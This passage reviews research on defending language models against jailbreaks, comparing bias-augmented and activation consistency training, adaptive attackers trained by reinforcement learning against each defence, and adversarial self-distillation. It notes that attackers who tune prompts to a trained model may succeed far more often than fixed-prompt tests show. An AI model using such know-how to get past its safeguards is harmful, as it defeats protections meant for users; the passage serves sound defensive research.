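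This matters because, in the image experiments, networks trained against a narrow set of attacks could fail completely against PGD. Irpan and colleagues included some unfamiliar jailbreaks in their tests, so their models had learned more than the training examples, but the test prompts were also fixed. An attacker who can adjust prompts to the trained model might succeed much more often than the 6% measured for BCT on Gemini.

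*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate small attacker model for each combination of model and defence. It reports that activation consistency training (ACT) lowers attack success on open-weight reasoning models, which is stronger evidence than a result on fixed prompts. To compare consistency training with training on fixed answers in this way, researchers would need to train new attackers against both kinds of model.

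*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the jailbreak tests of BCT to five models but does not test ACT on jailbreaks, so it cannot confirm Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT prevents more jailbreaks than ACT.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to adversarial training in the strict sense. The current model begins an answer to an adversarial prompt, and a copy of the model, which is given only the original request and the answer so far, provides a target for each next token. The model can therefore learn to correct itself partway through a harmful answer. BCT trains only on the clean answer, so it gives the model no practice at this. The targets in the newer method still come from the model's own response to the original request, so the method depends on that response being safe.
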